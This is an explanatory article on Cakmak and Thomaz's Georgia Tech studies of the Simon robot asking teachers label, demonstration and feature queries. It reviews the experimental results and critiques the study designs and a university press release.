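# Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz on robot learners that ask good questions

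## Learning from people, and a first robot that asked questions (to early 2010)

Between 2010 and 2012 Andrea Thomaz and Maya Cakmak, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, studied what happens when a robot asks questions of the person teaching it. Thomaz directed the university's Socially Intelligent Machines Lab, and Cakmak was a doctoral student there. Thomaz later founded Diligent Robotics, which makes a hospital delivery robot called Moxi, and led it until Serve Robotics acquired it in January 2026, according to her biography in *The Robot Teammate* (2026), a talk announcement from the Fred Hutch cancer center. The University of Washington's *People* page lists Cakmak as a professor working on assistive robotics and human-robot interaction.

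The lab wanted robots that people with no training in robotics could teach. MIT Technology Review's *Andrea Thomaz* (2009), a profile from the year the magazine honored her, explained that robots should learn from their users "so that experts don't have to program every task." Thomaz called the approach Socially Guided Machine Learning. The designer builds the learning algorithm around the way people already teach, instead of expecting people to find out how the algorithm works.

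For some tasks, a robot has little alternative to learning from people. In her doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, Cakmak (2012) gives the example of emptying a dishwasher. Every home has its own rules about what goes where, and the people who live there often can't put those rules into words. No engineer could write them down in advance, but the owner can show the robot a few correctly filled cupboards.

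### Showing, and being asked

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot a task by showing it how, often by moving its arm through the motion. By 2012 the field was about three decades old, but Cakmak found few studies with ordinary users. Usually the only teacher was the person who had built the system and so knew which demonstrations it needed.

Other people don't know which demonstrations a robot needs, so they repeat some unnecessarily and leave out others. Cakmak imagines a robot that is learning to fold laundry. To the robot, long and short pants may be the same object, so one demonstration covers both, but the owner sees two kinds of garment and demonstrates each. The same owner may assume that a lesson on T-shirts covers sweaters, when the robot cannot generalize from one to the other. Forgetfulness makes both errors worse, since after half an hour of folding, few people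 remember whether they have already done the towels.

One solution is active learning, a kind of machine learning in which the learner chooses what information to ask its teacher for. The reasoning is that the learner can tell better than the teacher what it is uncertain about. For example, a spam filter can pick out the email it finds hardest to classify and ask a person whether it is spam. Such a question is called a query. The savings can be large in sorting text, images and video, where raw material is plentiful and human labels cost money. But Cakmak notes that, for some more complicated kinds of rule, theorists have shown that choosing the examples gives little or no advantage over taking them at random.

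Researchers call whoever answers the queries an oracle. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) pointed out in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* that most of the reported gains came from tests in which a program, rather than a person, supplied the labels. Unlike a person, such a program answers every query immediately and never loses patience.

When people did the labeling, they were often paid workers at a screen, answering the same question hundreds of times. A robot in a kitchen has to move its arm or get an object moved before it has anything to ask about, then make clear what it is asking, all while the teacher stands and watches. Cakmak put the likely limit at one to two dozen questions in a sitting. The teacher also has a lesson in mind and may ignore the question, misunderstand it, or answer it wrongly. But a teacher can also volunteer a useful example that the robot didn't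 request, which the usual oracle does not do.

### Simon and the paper shapes

These studies used Simon, an upper-body humanoid robot that Meka Robotics developed with Georgia Tech researchers. Simon has two arms with seven joints each, hands that can grasp and point, eyes with lids, and movable ears that light up in any color. It is designed to work face to face with a person standing across a table.

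Twenty-four paper cutouts lie on the table, one for each combination of four colors, three shapes (square, triangle, circle) and two sizes. A teacher makes an example by placing one piece above another in front of Simon. Any of the 24 can go on top and any of the other 23 below, which gives 552 possible pairs. An overhead camera identifies the pieces, partly by counting corners, and the software treats a circle as a shape with eight. The teacher then tells Simon whether the pair is, for example, a house, or tests the robot by asking it. Simon learns only to recognize which pairs count, not to build them, much as the dishwasher robot would have to learn what a properly filled cupboard looks like before it could fill one.

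This world is small enough for a reader to follow the learning exactly. In the version in Cakmak and colleagues' 2010 journal article, a HOUSE is a pink triangle on top of a square. Each pair has six features: the color, shape and size of the top and bottom pieces. Only the top color, top shape and bottom shape matter for a house. Simon represents the concept as a list of required values and has to learn which values are on the list.

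Suppose the teacher shows a large pink triangle on a large yellow square and calls it a house. The value of each of the six features could be either essential or incidental, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit this example. They range from the strictest, which covers only this exact pair, to the loosest, which covers any pair. The set of rules that best fit the examples so far is called the version space, and teaching means shrinking it to one rule.

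Simon could then ask about the same pair with an orange triangle in place of the pink one. The answer would be no under the 32 rules that require pink and yes under the other 32, so either answer eliminates half of the 64 rules. Asking about each of the other features in turn also halves the number of remaining rules, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Six answers after the first example therefore identify the rule with certainty.

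Simon finds such questions by a method called query by committee. The surviving rules form the committee, each one votes on whether a candidate pair is a house, and the robot asks about a pair that splits the vote as evenly as possible. Cakmak gives an example from late in the lesson, when eight rules are left. All eight require a pink top piece and none depends on size, but they differ on whether the top must be a triangle, whether the bottom must be a square, and whether the bottom must be yellow. All eight vote yes on a large pink triangle over a small yellow square, so asking about it would eliminate no rules. A pink circle over a yellow circle gets two votes for and six against, and since the true answer is no, asking would eliminate only two rules. A pink triangle over a green square splits the committee four to four, so it is the best of the three to ask about. In Popular Science's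 *Brilliant 10* (2012), Thomaz described the process as "whittling away the hypothesis space."

To allow for human error, Simon's version of the method keeps whichever rules agree with the most examples, so a rule that one bad label has pushed out can come back. A strict learner would permanently discard a rule the first time an example contradicted it, so a single misspoken label could eliminate the right answer.

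With a yes-or-no question, a robot can guarantee eliminating at most half of the remaining rules, because it doesn't know what the answer will be. A teacher does know, and one who understood the algorithm could follow the first house with a second that differs in every irrelevant feature (both sizes and the bottom color), cutting the 64 rules to eight. Three near misses, each wrong in one essential feature, would then leave only the correct rule. That makes five examples, compared with seven for a robot that picks its own after the first. An expert teacher can therefore make learning faster than active learning does, but active learning is the fastest method that doesn't depend on an expert, and the lab had decided not to count on having one.

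### The pilot study

Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tested the method with nine people in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, a paper for the 2010 Human-Robot Interaction conference. Crystal Chao, the first author, was another doctoral student in the lab. Besides speed, the three researchers hoped for a benefit they called transparency. A question shows where the robot is unsure, so a teacher who hears enough of them should come to understand what the robot knows and what it doesn't.

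Each participant taught Simon four concepts, continuing with each until satisfied that the robot had learned it or had stopped improving. The concepts ranged from "house," which only eight of the 552 pairs satisfied, to "rainbow," which meant any two pieces of different colors. The pilot's rules had three features beyond those in the worked example, which recorded whether the two pieces matched in color, shape or size. With two of the nine participants, Simon only nodded or shook its head when tested. With the other seven, it also shrugged when uncertain and made a query after every labeled example.

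The lab was still working on Simon's speech, and the robot could not yet pick up the pieces, so the researchers built each query from three nonverbal signals. Simon pointed at the top or bottom piece to show which one to replace. It looked toward one of six groups of cutouts on the table to show the replacement's shape and size. Then its ears lit up in the replacement's color. If Simon pointed at the bottom piece, looked at the small circles and turned its ears red, the query meant "Can we put the small red circle here?" The participants knew that Simon might try to communicate about their examples, but nobody had told them what gestures to expect.

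Five of the seven misread the gestures. Some thought that Simon was pointing at a shape because it was relevant to the concept, and red ears could be mistaken for anger. These five understood that the robot was asking for more examples, but not which ones.

Chao and colleagues therefore sorted the participants into three groups after the fact. The two who had understood the queries taught Simon to an average accuracy of 93.75% in about 20 minutes. The two whose robot asked nothing reached 79.52% in about 25 minutes, and the five who had misunderstood the queries reached 70.76% in about 32 minutes. The accuracy score covers all 552 pairs and penalizes a learned rule both for missing true cases and for accepting false ones.

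The groups of two, two and five people were too small to support statistical conclusions, as the researchers said themselves. Sorting people by whether they understood an unexplained gesture also makes their scores hard to compare, because those who understood it may simply be better at this kind of puzzle. The gap between the two lower scores is uncertain too, because the paper's text gives 70.76% as the average for both of those groups together, while its table gives that figure only for the people who misread the gesture.

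One of the two teachers who understood Simon's queries did everything the robot asked and tested it only after the questions stopped. All four of his concepts were learned perfectly. The other teacher didn't understand the queries until the third concept. His third and fourth concepts were also learned perfectly, while the group average implies that his first two came out at around 75%. Practice could explain some of that improvement, but we would also expect it if the queries worked once a teacher understood them.

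Chao and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for why a misunderstood question might be worse than no question. About 30% of the misreaders' examples taught Simon nothing new, roughly twice the share for the two teachers who never saw a query. Those two had taken charge and worked through the colors and shapes systematically. The researchers suggest that the misreaders stopped keeping track of the lesson because the robot seemed to be doing it for them. When it then shrugged at a test, they offered more examples more or less at random.

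The hoped-for transparency didn't appear either, except for the participant who had cooperated fully. He correctly believed that Simon had learned everything. The other participants' beliefs about what Simon had learned were unrelated to what it had learned. Some thought Simon had only half learned a concept that it already knew perfectly.

Both people who understood the queries wanted more say in the lesson. The cooperative one was glad that Simon could work out what it needed, and he stopped keeping track, but he grew skeptical when the questions ended and tested the robot at length. He also added examples of his own, just in case, and about 12% of what he showed Simon was redundant. The other thought it inefficient to change only one piece at a time, and a teacher who knows the rule can indeed sometimes do better by changing both. He said he wanted to "disobey" the robot but sometimes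 "gave in" out of "pity." One person who had misread Simon's gestures later learned what they meant and felt bad for having left its questions unanswered.

The two people who had taught a robot that asked no questions were no happier. They had full control of the teaching, but they told the interviewer they wished Simon would ask them something, or that they could ask Simon what it didn't understand.

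This left two problems. The unclear questions looked easier to fix, and Chao and colleagues decided to postpone the full experiment until Simon could speak or handle the pieces itself. The balance of control was harder, because teachers had been dissatisfied both with a robot that asked after every example and with one that never asked. The researchers concluded that Simon should sometimes lead and sometimes follow, but they had no rule for when to switch. That was the subject of a study with 24 people later the same year.

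## When the robot should ask: 24 people teach Simon (2010)

By the time of the larger study Simon could speak, which removed the ambiguity of the pilot's gestures. It would ask, for example, "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" while looking toward the large circles and turning its ears pink. In their June 2010 journal article, Cakmak and colleagues had 24 people each teach Simon four concepts, one in each of four teaching modes:

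- **No queries.** The teacher chooses and labels every example and can test Simon at any time.
- **Queries every turn.** Simon makes a query after every example the teacher labels.
- **Conditional queries.** Simon decides when to make a query.
- **Queries on request.** Simon makes a query only when the teacher says, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

In the conditional mode, Simon was supposed to stay quiet while the teacher was doing well. According to the article, it asked a question if the teacher's last example was uninformative, or if more than 80% of the 552 possible pairs were no longer informative. Cakmak's thesis says it waited for two uninformative examples in a row, or until fewer than 2.17% of the pairs (12 of the 552) were still informative. Both accounts report the same results, so they can't both be right about the trigger. The article is probably more reliable, since the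 researchers wrote it closer to the experiment.

Everyone taught without queries first. The other three modes followed, with four people assigned to each of the six possible orders. Before the first lesson with queries, the experimenter explained what Simon might request and stressed that teachers didn't have to comply. They could show a different example or answer Simon's question with a question of their own. As in the pilot, the teacher decided when to end each lesson.

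### What Simon learned

The researchers scored the result with a measure called F1, which they had also used in the pilot. It combines precision, the share of the pairs Simon calls houses that really are houses, with recall, the share of the real houses that Simon recognizes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Simon learns that a house is a triangle on a square, but not that the triangle has to be pink, it will accept 64 pairs, including all 16 real houses. Recall is then 100%, precision is 25% and F1 is 40%. Accuracy would look much better, at 91%, because Simon also correctly rejects the other 488 pairs.

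The averages below come from Cakmak's thesis. The last three columns show teachers' ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher control rating means Simon had more control.

| Teaching mode | Final F1 | Teachers who taught the exact rule | Minutes per lesson | Simon's control | Simon's intelligence | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | 77.8% | 6 of 24 | 6.8 | 2.50 | 4.08 | 4.92 |
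| Queries every turn | 100% | 24 of 24 | 5.5 | 4.46 | 5.54 | 5.46 |
| Conditional queries | 98.6% | 23 of 24 | 5.7 | 3.25 | 5.12 | 5.46 |
| Queries on request | 97.5% | 20 of 24 | 6.3 | 3.25 | 5.75 | 6.04 |

Simon learned significantly better in all three modes with queries than in the mode without them, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz looked more closely at the 24 lessons without queries. Fourteen teachers brought Simon to a perfect F1, and the other ten stopped while Simon was still making mistakes. Only six taught the exact rule, which means leaving only one rule in the version space. That is harder than getting Simon to answer correctly, because Simon answers by majority vote of the remaining rules, and the majority can be right about every pair while several rules remain. Late in a lesson,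 only a few of the 552 pairs can show Simon what it still has to learn, and a person has trouble finding them.

Because the lesson without queries always came first, practice might explain some of the improvement. A second experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz allows a rough check. Twenty people each taught two concepts to an on-screen Simon that never made queries. Eight taught the exact rule in the first lesson. For the second lesson, the researchers asked ten of the 20 to use as few examples and tests as possible, and only two of those ten taught the exact rule. This request probably made them stop early, which limits what the result can show about practice. Still, the result gives no evidence that one lesson of practice could raise the share of successful teachers from a quarter to more than 80%.

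The on-screen lessons weaken the F1 result, however. In the first one, teachers reached an average F1 of 97% without queries, about as high as people reached with queries on the physical robot. Cakmak and Thomaz attribute this to the faster pace on screen, which made it easy to test Simon many times. Queries may therefore have helped in the main study partly by making up for the robot's slowness. The finding that queries help pin down the exact rule seems more robust.

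Lessons with queries were between half a minute and a minute and a half shorter than lessons without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Simon made a query every turn, it had learned the exact rule after an average of 8.3 labeled examples, but people kept teaching, and the lessons ran to about 20 steps, including the teachers' tests.

The teachers didn't know Simon had finished learning. After each lesson, they estimated what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly. Without queries, the average estimate was 88%, about 10 points above Simon's F1 score. With queries, teachers underrated Simon by 4 to 6 points. Cakmak and colleagues consider overrating the more dangerous error because it leads people to stop teaching too soon.

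This comparison is only approximate. The percentage of objects identified correctly can be much higher than F1, as it is for the house with a triangle of any color. And once Simon has learned a concept perfectly, as it did for all 24 teachers with queries every turn, an estimate can only be correct or too low. Teachers rated the clarity of their picture of what Simon knew at 5.1 to 5.2 out of 7 with queries, compared with 4.1 without, but they still didn't know that Simon had finished learning.

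### Who should decide when

Even when the robot made a query every turn, teachers rated the balance of control near the midpoint of the scale. That was still significantly more control for the robot than in any other mode. Teachers disagreed about whether they liked it. One found the teaching easy "because I didn't have to think," another complained that it "turned my brain off," and a third felt "unnecessary."

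One teacher found conditional queries "more of a dialog", but they confused others because their timing seemed random. Teachers complained least about queries on request. Some disliked the effort of prompting Simon, and those who forgot to prompt it were in effect teaching without queries, which may be why four of the 24 failed to teach the exact rule in this mode.

Teachers also rated queries on request the most enjoyable, and the journal article reports that they were significantly more enjoyable than no queries. The table of significance tests in Cakmak's thesis instead marks the difference for conditional queries as significant, but two of its columns seem to be swapped. Teachers rated conditional queries slightly harder than no queries and queries on request slightly easier, but the table's test statistics for difficulty show the reverse. Switching the columns removes this contradiction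 and makes the thesis agree with the article.

When people had to choose between the two compromises in the survey, 16 preferred queries on request and eight preferred conditional queries. If nobody had a real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time.

The design raises a further doubt because it always paired each mode with the same concept. Everyone taught HOUSE without queries, SNOWMAN with queries every turn, ALIEN with conditional queries and ICE CREAM with queries on request. The survey named the sessions after the objects, so the choice on the screen was between ALIEN and ICE CREAM. All four concepts have three conditions, but only 10 of the 552 pairs are aliens (a green circle above any other green piece), while 28 are snowmen (a small circle above any other circle). Many teachers also judged a mode's difficulty by how intuitive its object seemed.

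So the preference for queries on request may partly reflect a preference for ice cream. The written comments are better evidence because they are about the asking itself. One teacher "enjoyed being able to direct the process more," and others said this mode felt the most natural. Cakmak and colleagues concluded that people like a robot that takes some initiative but want to control when it does. They expected the best mode to vary from person to person.

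### What a good teacher can add

Another reason not to let the robot choose every example is that an ideal teacher can need far fewer examples than an ideal questioner. To teach a house, the teacher needs five and the questioner seven. For a rule with r conditions over n features, the teacher needs the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1 examples, while the questioner needs n + 1, counting a first positive example from the teacher. With 20 features and the same three conditions, the teacher would need five examples and the questioner 21.

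The saving comes from the teacher's second example, which changes every irrelevant feature at once. If Simon asked about the same pair, a yes would leave eight of the 64 possible rules, but a no would eliminate only those eight and leave 56. Simon therefore has to test one feature at a time, and a teacher who only answers its queries can't use their knowledge of the rule to choose better examples.

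Few of the 24 teachers had this skill, though, and in the lessons without queries only two gave an example that changed everything irrelevant at once. Explaining the strategy helped only partly. When Cakmak and Thomaz described it to ten of the people who taught on screen, seven gave the powerful second example, but only one completed the lesson in five examples. Most had trouble with the near misses that should follow, where the teacher breaks one condition at a time. The concept in that lesson was ICE CREAM, a circle above a yellow triangle, and they would, for instance, change the triangle's color and then change it again to another wrong color, which taught Simon nothing new.

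Simon is good at those near misses, which suggests that the teacher should give two well-chosen positive examples and then invite the robot's queries, for a total of five examples. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) argued on these grounds in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* for sharing the choice of examples. In a test described in Cakmak's thesis, ten people received those instructions for teaching the on-screen Simon, and their examples were close to the most informative ones available. Ten others could invite queries but had no advice on how to teach, and their examples were not close to the most informative.

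Later theory supports sharing control between teacher and learner more generally. In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) analyzed a simple form of this sharing mathematically and found an advantage over both purely human-led and purely computer-led training, whether the teacher was ideal or no help at all.

### Why teachers left queries unanswered

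A query helps only if the teacher answers it. Cakmak and colleagues called the share of queries answered "compliance" and knew of no earlier work on it. They counted a query as answered if the teacher labeled the requested pair in the next turn. Teachers answered 79% of queries when Simon asked every turn, 69% of conditional queries and 66% of queries on request. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would answer more readily when Simon asked less often. The 66% figure is especially odd because the teachers had invited those queries.

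One explanation the researchers give is that many of the unanswered queries were useless. Simon could ask for only one piece to be changed at a time. If an informative pair differed from the pair on the table in both pieces, Simon needed two requests, and the intermediate pair might teach it nothing. This happened more often with conditional queries, because Simon tended not to ask until few informative pairs were left, and these were seldom one change away from the pair on the table.

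The thesis divides the queries in these two modes into informative and uninformative ones, and the results fit this explanation well. About 7% of queries were uninformative when Simon asked every turn, compared with 26% in the conditional mode. Teachers declined most of the uninformative queries in both modes. They answered informative queries at similar rates, roughly 84% when Simon asked every turn and 87% in the conditional mode.

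People were evidently good at recognizing a pointless query. Some tested Simon on the requested pair before labeling it and found that Simon already knew the answer. One teacher said he then "couldn't be sure" Simon was asking for the right examples. The researchers counted testing Simon instead of labeling the pair as not answering, even though the instructions allowed it. Compliance therefore understates how many people took Simon's queries seriously.

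The other explanation is that teachers decide early who is in charge. In the conditional and on-request modes, Simon was mostly silent at the start, so the teacher took the lead and began following a plan. A later query could then seem out of place, however informative it was. This might explain the low figure for queries on request, which the thesis doesn't split into informative and uninformative ones. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

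Based on this, Cakmak and colleagues recommended that a robot avoid uninformative queries, which erode the teacher's trust in its other queries. They also recommended that the robot either take control early or leave it to the teacher, and then keep to that arrangement. They suspected that the best query fits what the teacher is trying to do as well as what the algorithm needs. Up to this point, Simon had only asked teachers to label complete examples.

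## What the robot should ask: three kinds of query (2011 to March 2012)

Asking for labels suited the paper shapes because each pair was a finished object that the teacher could look at and judge. But much of the work people want from a household robot involves movement, such as pouring a drink or salting a salad, and the usual query doesn't carry over to that.

A robot that chooses from a short list of actions can stop and ask which one to take, but pouring has no such list. One common way to describe pouring is to use six numbers for the position and orientation of the robot's hand and treat each action as a small change in those numbers. Cakmak explains in her thesis that the usual query would then require the robot to stop with its arm in some pose and ask for the next tiny shift and rotation. The answer would have to fit into a whole motion that ends with the drink in the cup. Nobody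 can answer such a question, because a single instant of a pour means nothing to people, although they can perform or judge a whole one.

### Label, demonstration and feature queries

The robot therefore has to ask about more than a single instant. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) describes three kinds of query that do this. In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it is correct. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation, for example by moving its hand to a starting pose, and asks the teacher to show the task from there. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether height matters.

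| Query | What the robot fixes | What the teacher supplies | What a "no" leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The whole motion | A verdict on the motion | Which part was wrong |
| Demonstration | The situation, often the starting pose | A whole motion | Does not apply, because the answer is a motion |
| Feature | One aspect of the task | A fact about that aspect | Depends on the wording |

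A yes to a label query gives the robot one more demonstration to learn from, but a no is harder to use. The robot may have started in a good place and moved well until it tipped the cup too early, but the answer covers the whole motion, so the robot can't tell which part to change. Methods for learning from demonstration are also designed for correct examples only, because people don't normally demonstrate what not to do. The robot can still adjust its model to make the rejected motion less likely, or avoid similar motions in later queries.

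The wording of a feature query determines how much the robot learns from a "no". If the robot asks whether height matters, "no" means it can vary the height freely, while "yes" means it still has to find out which heights are acceptable. If it asks whether the height has to stay as it is, "no" means only that some other height would also work.

Feature queries came from software that sorts text. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) had people judge which features of a text were relevant to its category, as well as label whole documents. Judging a feature took much less time on average than labeling a document, and people identified more than half of the most relevant features. This works well with text because the features are words, which people understand. A robot's features are more obscure. Few people could say whether the hand's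 rotation about its x-axis matters for pouring soda, but the robot can rotate its hand and ask whether that matters.

### How the queries fit together

A year earlier, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, had worked out how a robot could combine such questions while learning to pour water into a cup. They began with five demonstrations, which they recorded by moving the robot's arm. From these the robot learns where pouring can start, where it can end, and how to move in between. It describes the starting poses by their average and their spread, and does the same for the end poses. For the movement, it averages the velocities it has recorded:

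velocity at pose x = Σ K(x, xᵢ) · vᵢ

Here xᵢ is a pose from one of the demonstrations and vᵢ is the hand's velocity at that pose. The weights K add up to one and are largest for the poses closest to x, so the robot moves roughly as the teacher did when the hand was nearby.

Suppose the robot asks, "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" and the teacher says no. The robot then moves its hand to a very different height and asks whether it can start there. It can expect a yes, which would greatly expand the range of places it can pour from. Next, the robot asks whether height matters at the end, and the teacher says yes. The robot tries an end pose at a height close to those it has already seen. The teacher rejects it, which helps the robot find the limit of the acceptable range. The robot can thus use the answer to a feature query to decide how far to stray in its next label query.

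The pouring example also shows when the robot should request a demonstration. Some of the motions it generates from its five demonstrations end in poses outside the range it knows. The robot can ask the teacher whether pouring can end in such a pose. If the teacher says yes, the robot only has to widen its range of end poses and doesn't need to change how it moves. If the teacher says no and the starting pose is a good one, the robot doesn't know how to pour from that starting pose and should ask for a demonstration.

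Cakmak and Thomaz suggested that the robot weigh what it could learn from a query against the time and effort the query would take and the risk of trying an unfamiliar motion. They also expected people to prefer a robot that finished its questions about the start before asking about the end. They had not yet tried the queries on people and had supplied the teacher's answers themselves.

### What people ask when they are learning

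In the first of the 2012 paper's two experiments, people took the robot's place as learners. Cakmak and Thomaz expected that the questions people typically ask would also be easy for people to answer.

Twelve participants each learned four tasks from videos, with two demonstrations of each. In two of the tasks, only the end result mattered: stacking colored circles in layers like a sandwich, and sorting blue objects into a bin like laundry. The other two were about movement: shaking a block over a bin like a salt shaker, and using a block to scoop from one container and pour into another. The plain objects kept people from relying on what they knew about real sandwiches, but the experimenter could still answer unexpected questions by thinking of the real task.

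After watching the video, participants had to ask at least three questions. They then performed the task twice, with the objects arranged differently each time, and could keep asking questions. The person who performed most accurately would win $10. In just under five hours, the 12 participants asked 487 questions, or about ten per person for each task.

On average, 82% of a participant's questions were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. The feature queries took four forms:

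- Does this feature have to have a certain value? (35%) One participant held up a green circle and asked, "The circle on the top, it has to be green?"
- Does this feature matter at all? (28%) "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?"
- Is this value allowed? (27%) "Can I do the motion without tilting this?"
- What values are allowed? (10%) "How far do I lower it?"

Some label queries covered only part of a task. The participant would do one step and ask whether it was right before going on to the next. Cakmak and Thomaz saw that a robot could also make these partial label queries. Because a "no" applies to a single step, the robot can identify which step it got wrong.

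Yes-or-no questions made up 81% of the total. The wording often showed which answer the person expected. One participant said, "I can use either hand, right?" after starting to move with the other hand.

People also used the objects and their own hands to clarify their questions. They did so in 74% of questions about the movement tasks and 46% of questions about the goal tasks. With movements, they usually acted out the value they were asking about, for instance by holding a block level while asking whether it could stay level. Others tried several grips in a row while asking whether the grip mattered. With goals, they more often pointed at an object or held it up.

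The instructions probably influenced these percentages. Participants were not supposed to ask what a task was for, because the researchers thought it would be impossible to explain a purpose to a robot. Someone who knows that a block stands for a salt shaker can work out several features at once, so participants who couldn't ask about purpose had more to ask about features.

Participants could also replay the videos as often as they liked. The researchers allowed this because a robot keeps a record of its demonstrations, but it gave people less reason to ask for another demonstration. The replays can't fully explain the 4%, though, because they only repeated the same two demonstrations and never showed the task from a new starting point.

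According to the protocol in Cakmak's thesis, the experimenter told participants that they could use the objects in their questions and gave the example "Can I do this?" This yes-or-no question makes sense only with a gesture or an object, so the example may also have raised the figures for both yes-or-no questions and questions that used gestures or objects. However, participants also heard that they could ask other kinds of question.

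Label and feature queries are not always easy to tell apart either. Someone who tilts a block and asks "Can I do this?" could be asking about the action or about the tilt. The paper doesn't mention a second person sorting the questions independently. But feature queries made up 82% of the questions and label queries 14%, so a fair number would have to be reclassified before feature queries were no longer the most common.

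### What teachers thought of Simon's questions

In the other experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal into a bowl, add salt to a salad and pour soda into a cup by moving its arm. The order of the skills varied from person to person. After demonstrating a skill twice, the teacher asked whether Simon had any questions, and Simon made two queries that the researchers had scripted.

Simon made label queries about the cereal, performing one pour that tipped the box too early and another that was correct but came from an unusual direction. For the salt it made demonstration queries, moving its hand to a starting pose closer to its body than most people would choose, and later to one high above the bowl. For the soda it made feature queries, asking "Should I keep this orientation at the start?" and "Can I pour at different heights?" It moved the bottle to show what it meant.

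At the end, the teachers picked the best and worst of the three kinds of query by three criteria. The table gives the number of teachers who made each choice and the average times.

| Query | Smartest / least smart | Most / least informative | Easiest / hardest to answer | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 / 6 | 4 / 6 | 10 / 4 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration | 2 / 11 | 8 / 8 | 3 / 7 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
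| Feature | 13 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 5 / 7 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant (p=0.001). Thirteen of the 18 teachers considered feature queries the smartest, and 11 considered demonstration queries the least smart. One teacher said the feature queries showed that "Simon understands task constraints at a high level, rather than just trajectories." Simon did not have this understanding, because the researchers had written the questions. The ranking therefore measures how intelligent each kind of question made the robot seem.

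The teachers didn't agree on which queries would teach Simon the most (p=0.94). The published counts give p=0.80 by the same test, which doesn't change the conclusion. Eight teachers called demonstration queries the most informative, and eight called them the least. The comments suggest that the teachers understood "informative" differently. One teacher liked the salt question because it gave the robot "more freedom" to choose new actions, while another thought a feature query provided more general information than a third or fourth demonstration would.

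The differences in ease were also not significant (p=0.21), although ten teachers found label queries the easiest. Feature queries got five votes for easiest and seven for hardest, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that the questions people ask most are the easiest for them to answer. One teacher wrote that the soda question "actually made me think."

The answering times show the same difficulty. The experimenter had to repeat some feature queries for a few teachers, none of whom were native English speakers. Without those cases, teachers took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer a feature query, close to the time they took to answer a label query. Label queries took the longest to ask because Simon had to perform the whole pour. Asking and answering together took about 17 seconds for either a label or a feature query and 31 seconds for a demonstration query. These times depend on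 how fast Simon moves and talks, so the order might differ for another robot.

Most teachers answered only yes or no, even when they knew more. One said yes when asked about a cereal pour but noted in the survey that it "would only work for a full box of cereal." Some didn't trust Simon to understand a longer answer.

The design is seriously flawed because each kind of query always came with the same skill. Cakmak and Thomaz considered the three skills similar enough for this not to matter, but they didn't test that. The survey form in the thesis makes the problem worse by identifying the queries as "Can I pour cereal like this?", "How do I add salt starting like this?" and "Does this matter for pouring coke?", so a teacher choosing among them was also choosing among cereal, salt and soda. Simon hadn't asked the soda question on the form. He had also deliberately made a mistake with the cereal,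 which probably made label queries look less smart.

The gap in smartness is probably too large for the choice of skill to explain all of it. But with two examples of each kind, the ranking may depend as much on those six questions as on general differences between label, demonstration and feature queries.

The recordings of the arm movements show a benefit of label queries that the rankings don't. Simon's correct cereal pour from an unusual direction was unlike any demonstration by the 18 teachers. The researchers think this is because people had trouble bending the arm's joints into that position, although Simon could reach it by itself. A robot that learns only from demonstrations would therefore miss a good way of pouring that a label query could reveal. However, the researchers had chosen this pour for Simon because they expected teachers to miss it, and a robot would need some way to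 find such motions itself.

### The advice and the press release

Cakmak and Thomaz advised designers to rely mainly on feature queries, though they acknowledged that these are the hardest for a robot to generate in a form people understand. Label queries are the alternative that a robot can produce easily and teachers can answer quickly. But a rejected motion teaches the robot less and may spill cereal on the table, so the researchers suggested trying partial label queries.

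They also recommended yes-or-no questions, because these leave the robot fewer possible answers to interpret, but thought the robot should learn to understand "sometimes" and "possibly" too. It could word a question to show which answer it expects, as people do. It should also act out whatever is hard to put into words, as Simon did when it asked about keeping its hand at about 90 degrees around the x-axis without mentioning degrees or axes.

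The advice about yes-or-no questions and acting things out has good support, because it addresses problems seen in the experiments. The preference for feature queries has weaker support, since it rests on how often people asked such questions under particular instructions and how smart the questions sounded when Simon asked them. The researchers looked for good questions because teachers in the earlier study had ignored ones they thought were poor. In this experiment the teachers invited every query and Simon waited for the answer, so the results can't show whether people are more willing to answer a question that sounds smart.

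Georgia Tech claimed more in its press release (2012) than the paper did. The release said the researchers had identified the questions most likely to characterize a "smooth and productive human-robot relationship," but neither experiment measured how productive the teaching was. It also described the participants as everyday people who were not programmers, while the paper gives only their numbers and sex.

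According to the release, the 82% figure showed a "clear cognitive preference" for feature queries. That may be true, but the replayable videos and the ban on asking about purpose could also have raised the figure. The release also called feature queries the "preferred" kind in the experiment with Simon, but the teachers there had only chosen the smartest question and never said which kind they would rather answer.

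Georgia Tech illustrated the three kinds of query with a single skill, pouring salt: "Can I pour salt like this?", "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?" and "Can I pour salt from any height?" The researchers' comparison would have been fairer if it had also used a single skill, but only its demonstration queries were about salt.

The release departs most from the evidence on learning. Neither experiment ran a learning algorithm, so Simon didn't use the teachers' answers, and the researchers said they couldn't directly compare how informative the queries were. When Cakmak made that comparison later in 2012, demonstration queries gave the best coverage, though these teachers had thought them the least smart.

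## Queries the robot generates itself, and later tests (from August 2012)

In the experiment with cereal, salt and soda, the researchers had written Simon's questions. They could find out which kind of question teaches a robot most only if Simon composed the questions itself and learned from the answers. Cakmak knew of no method that could generate label, demonstration and feature queries for the same skill, so she developed one for her August 2012 thesis.

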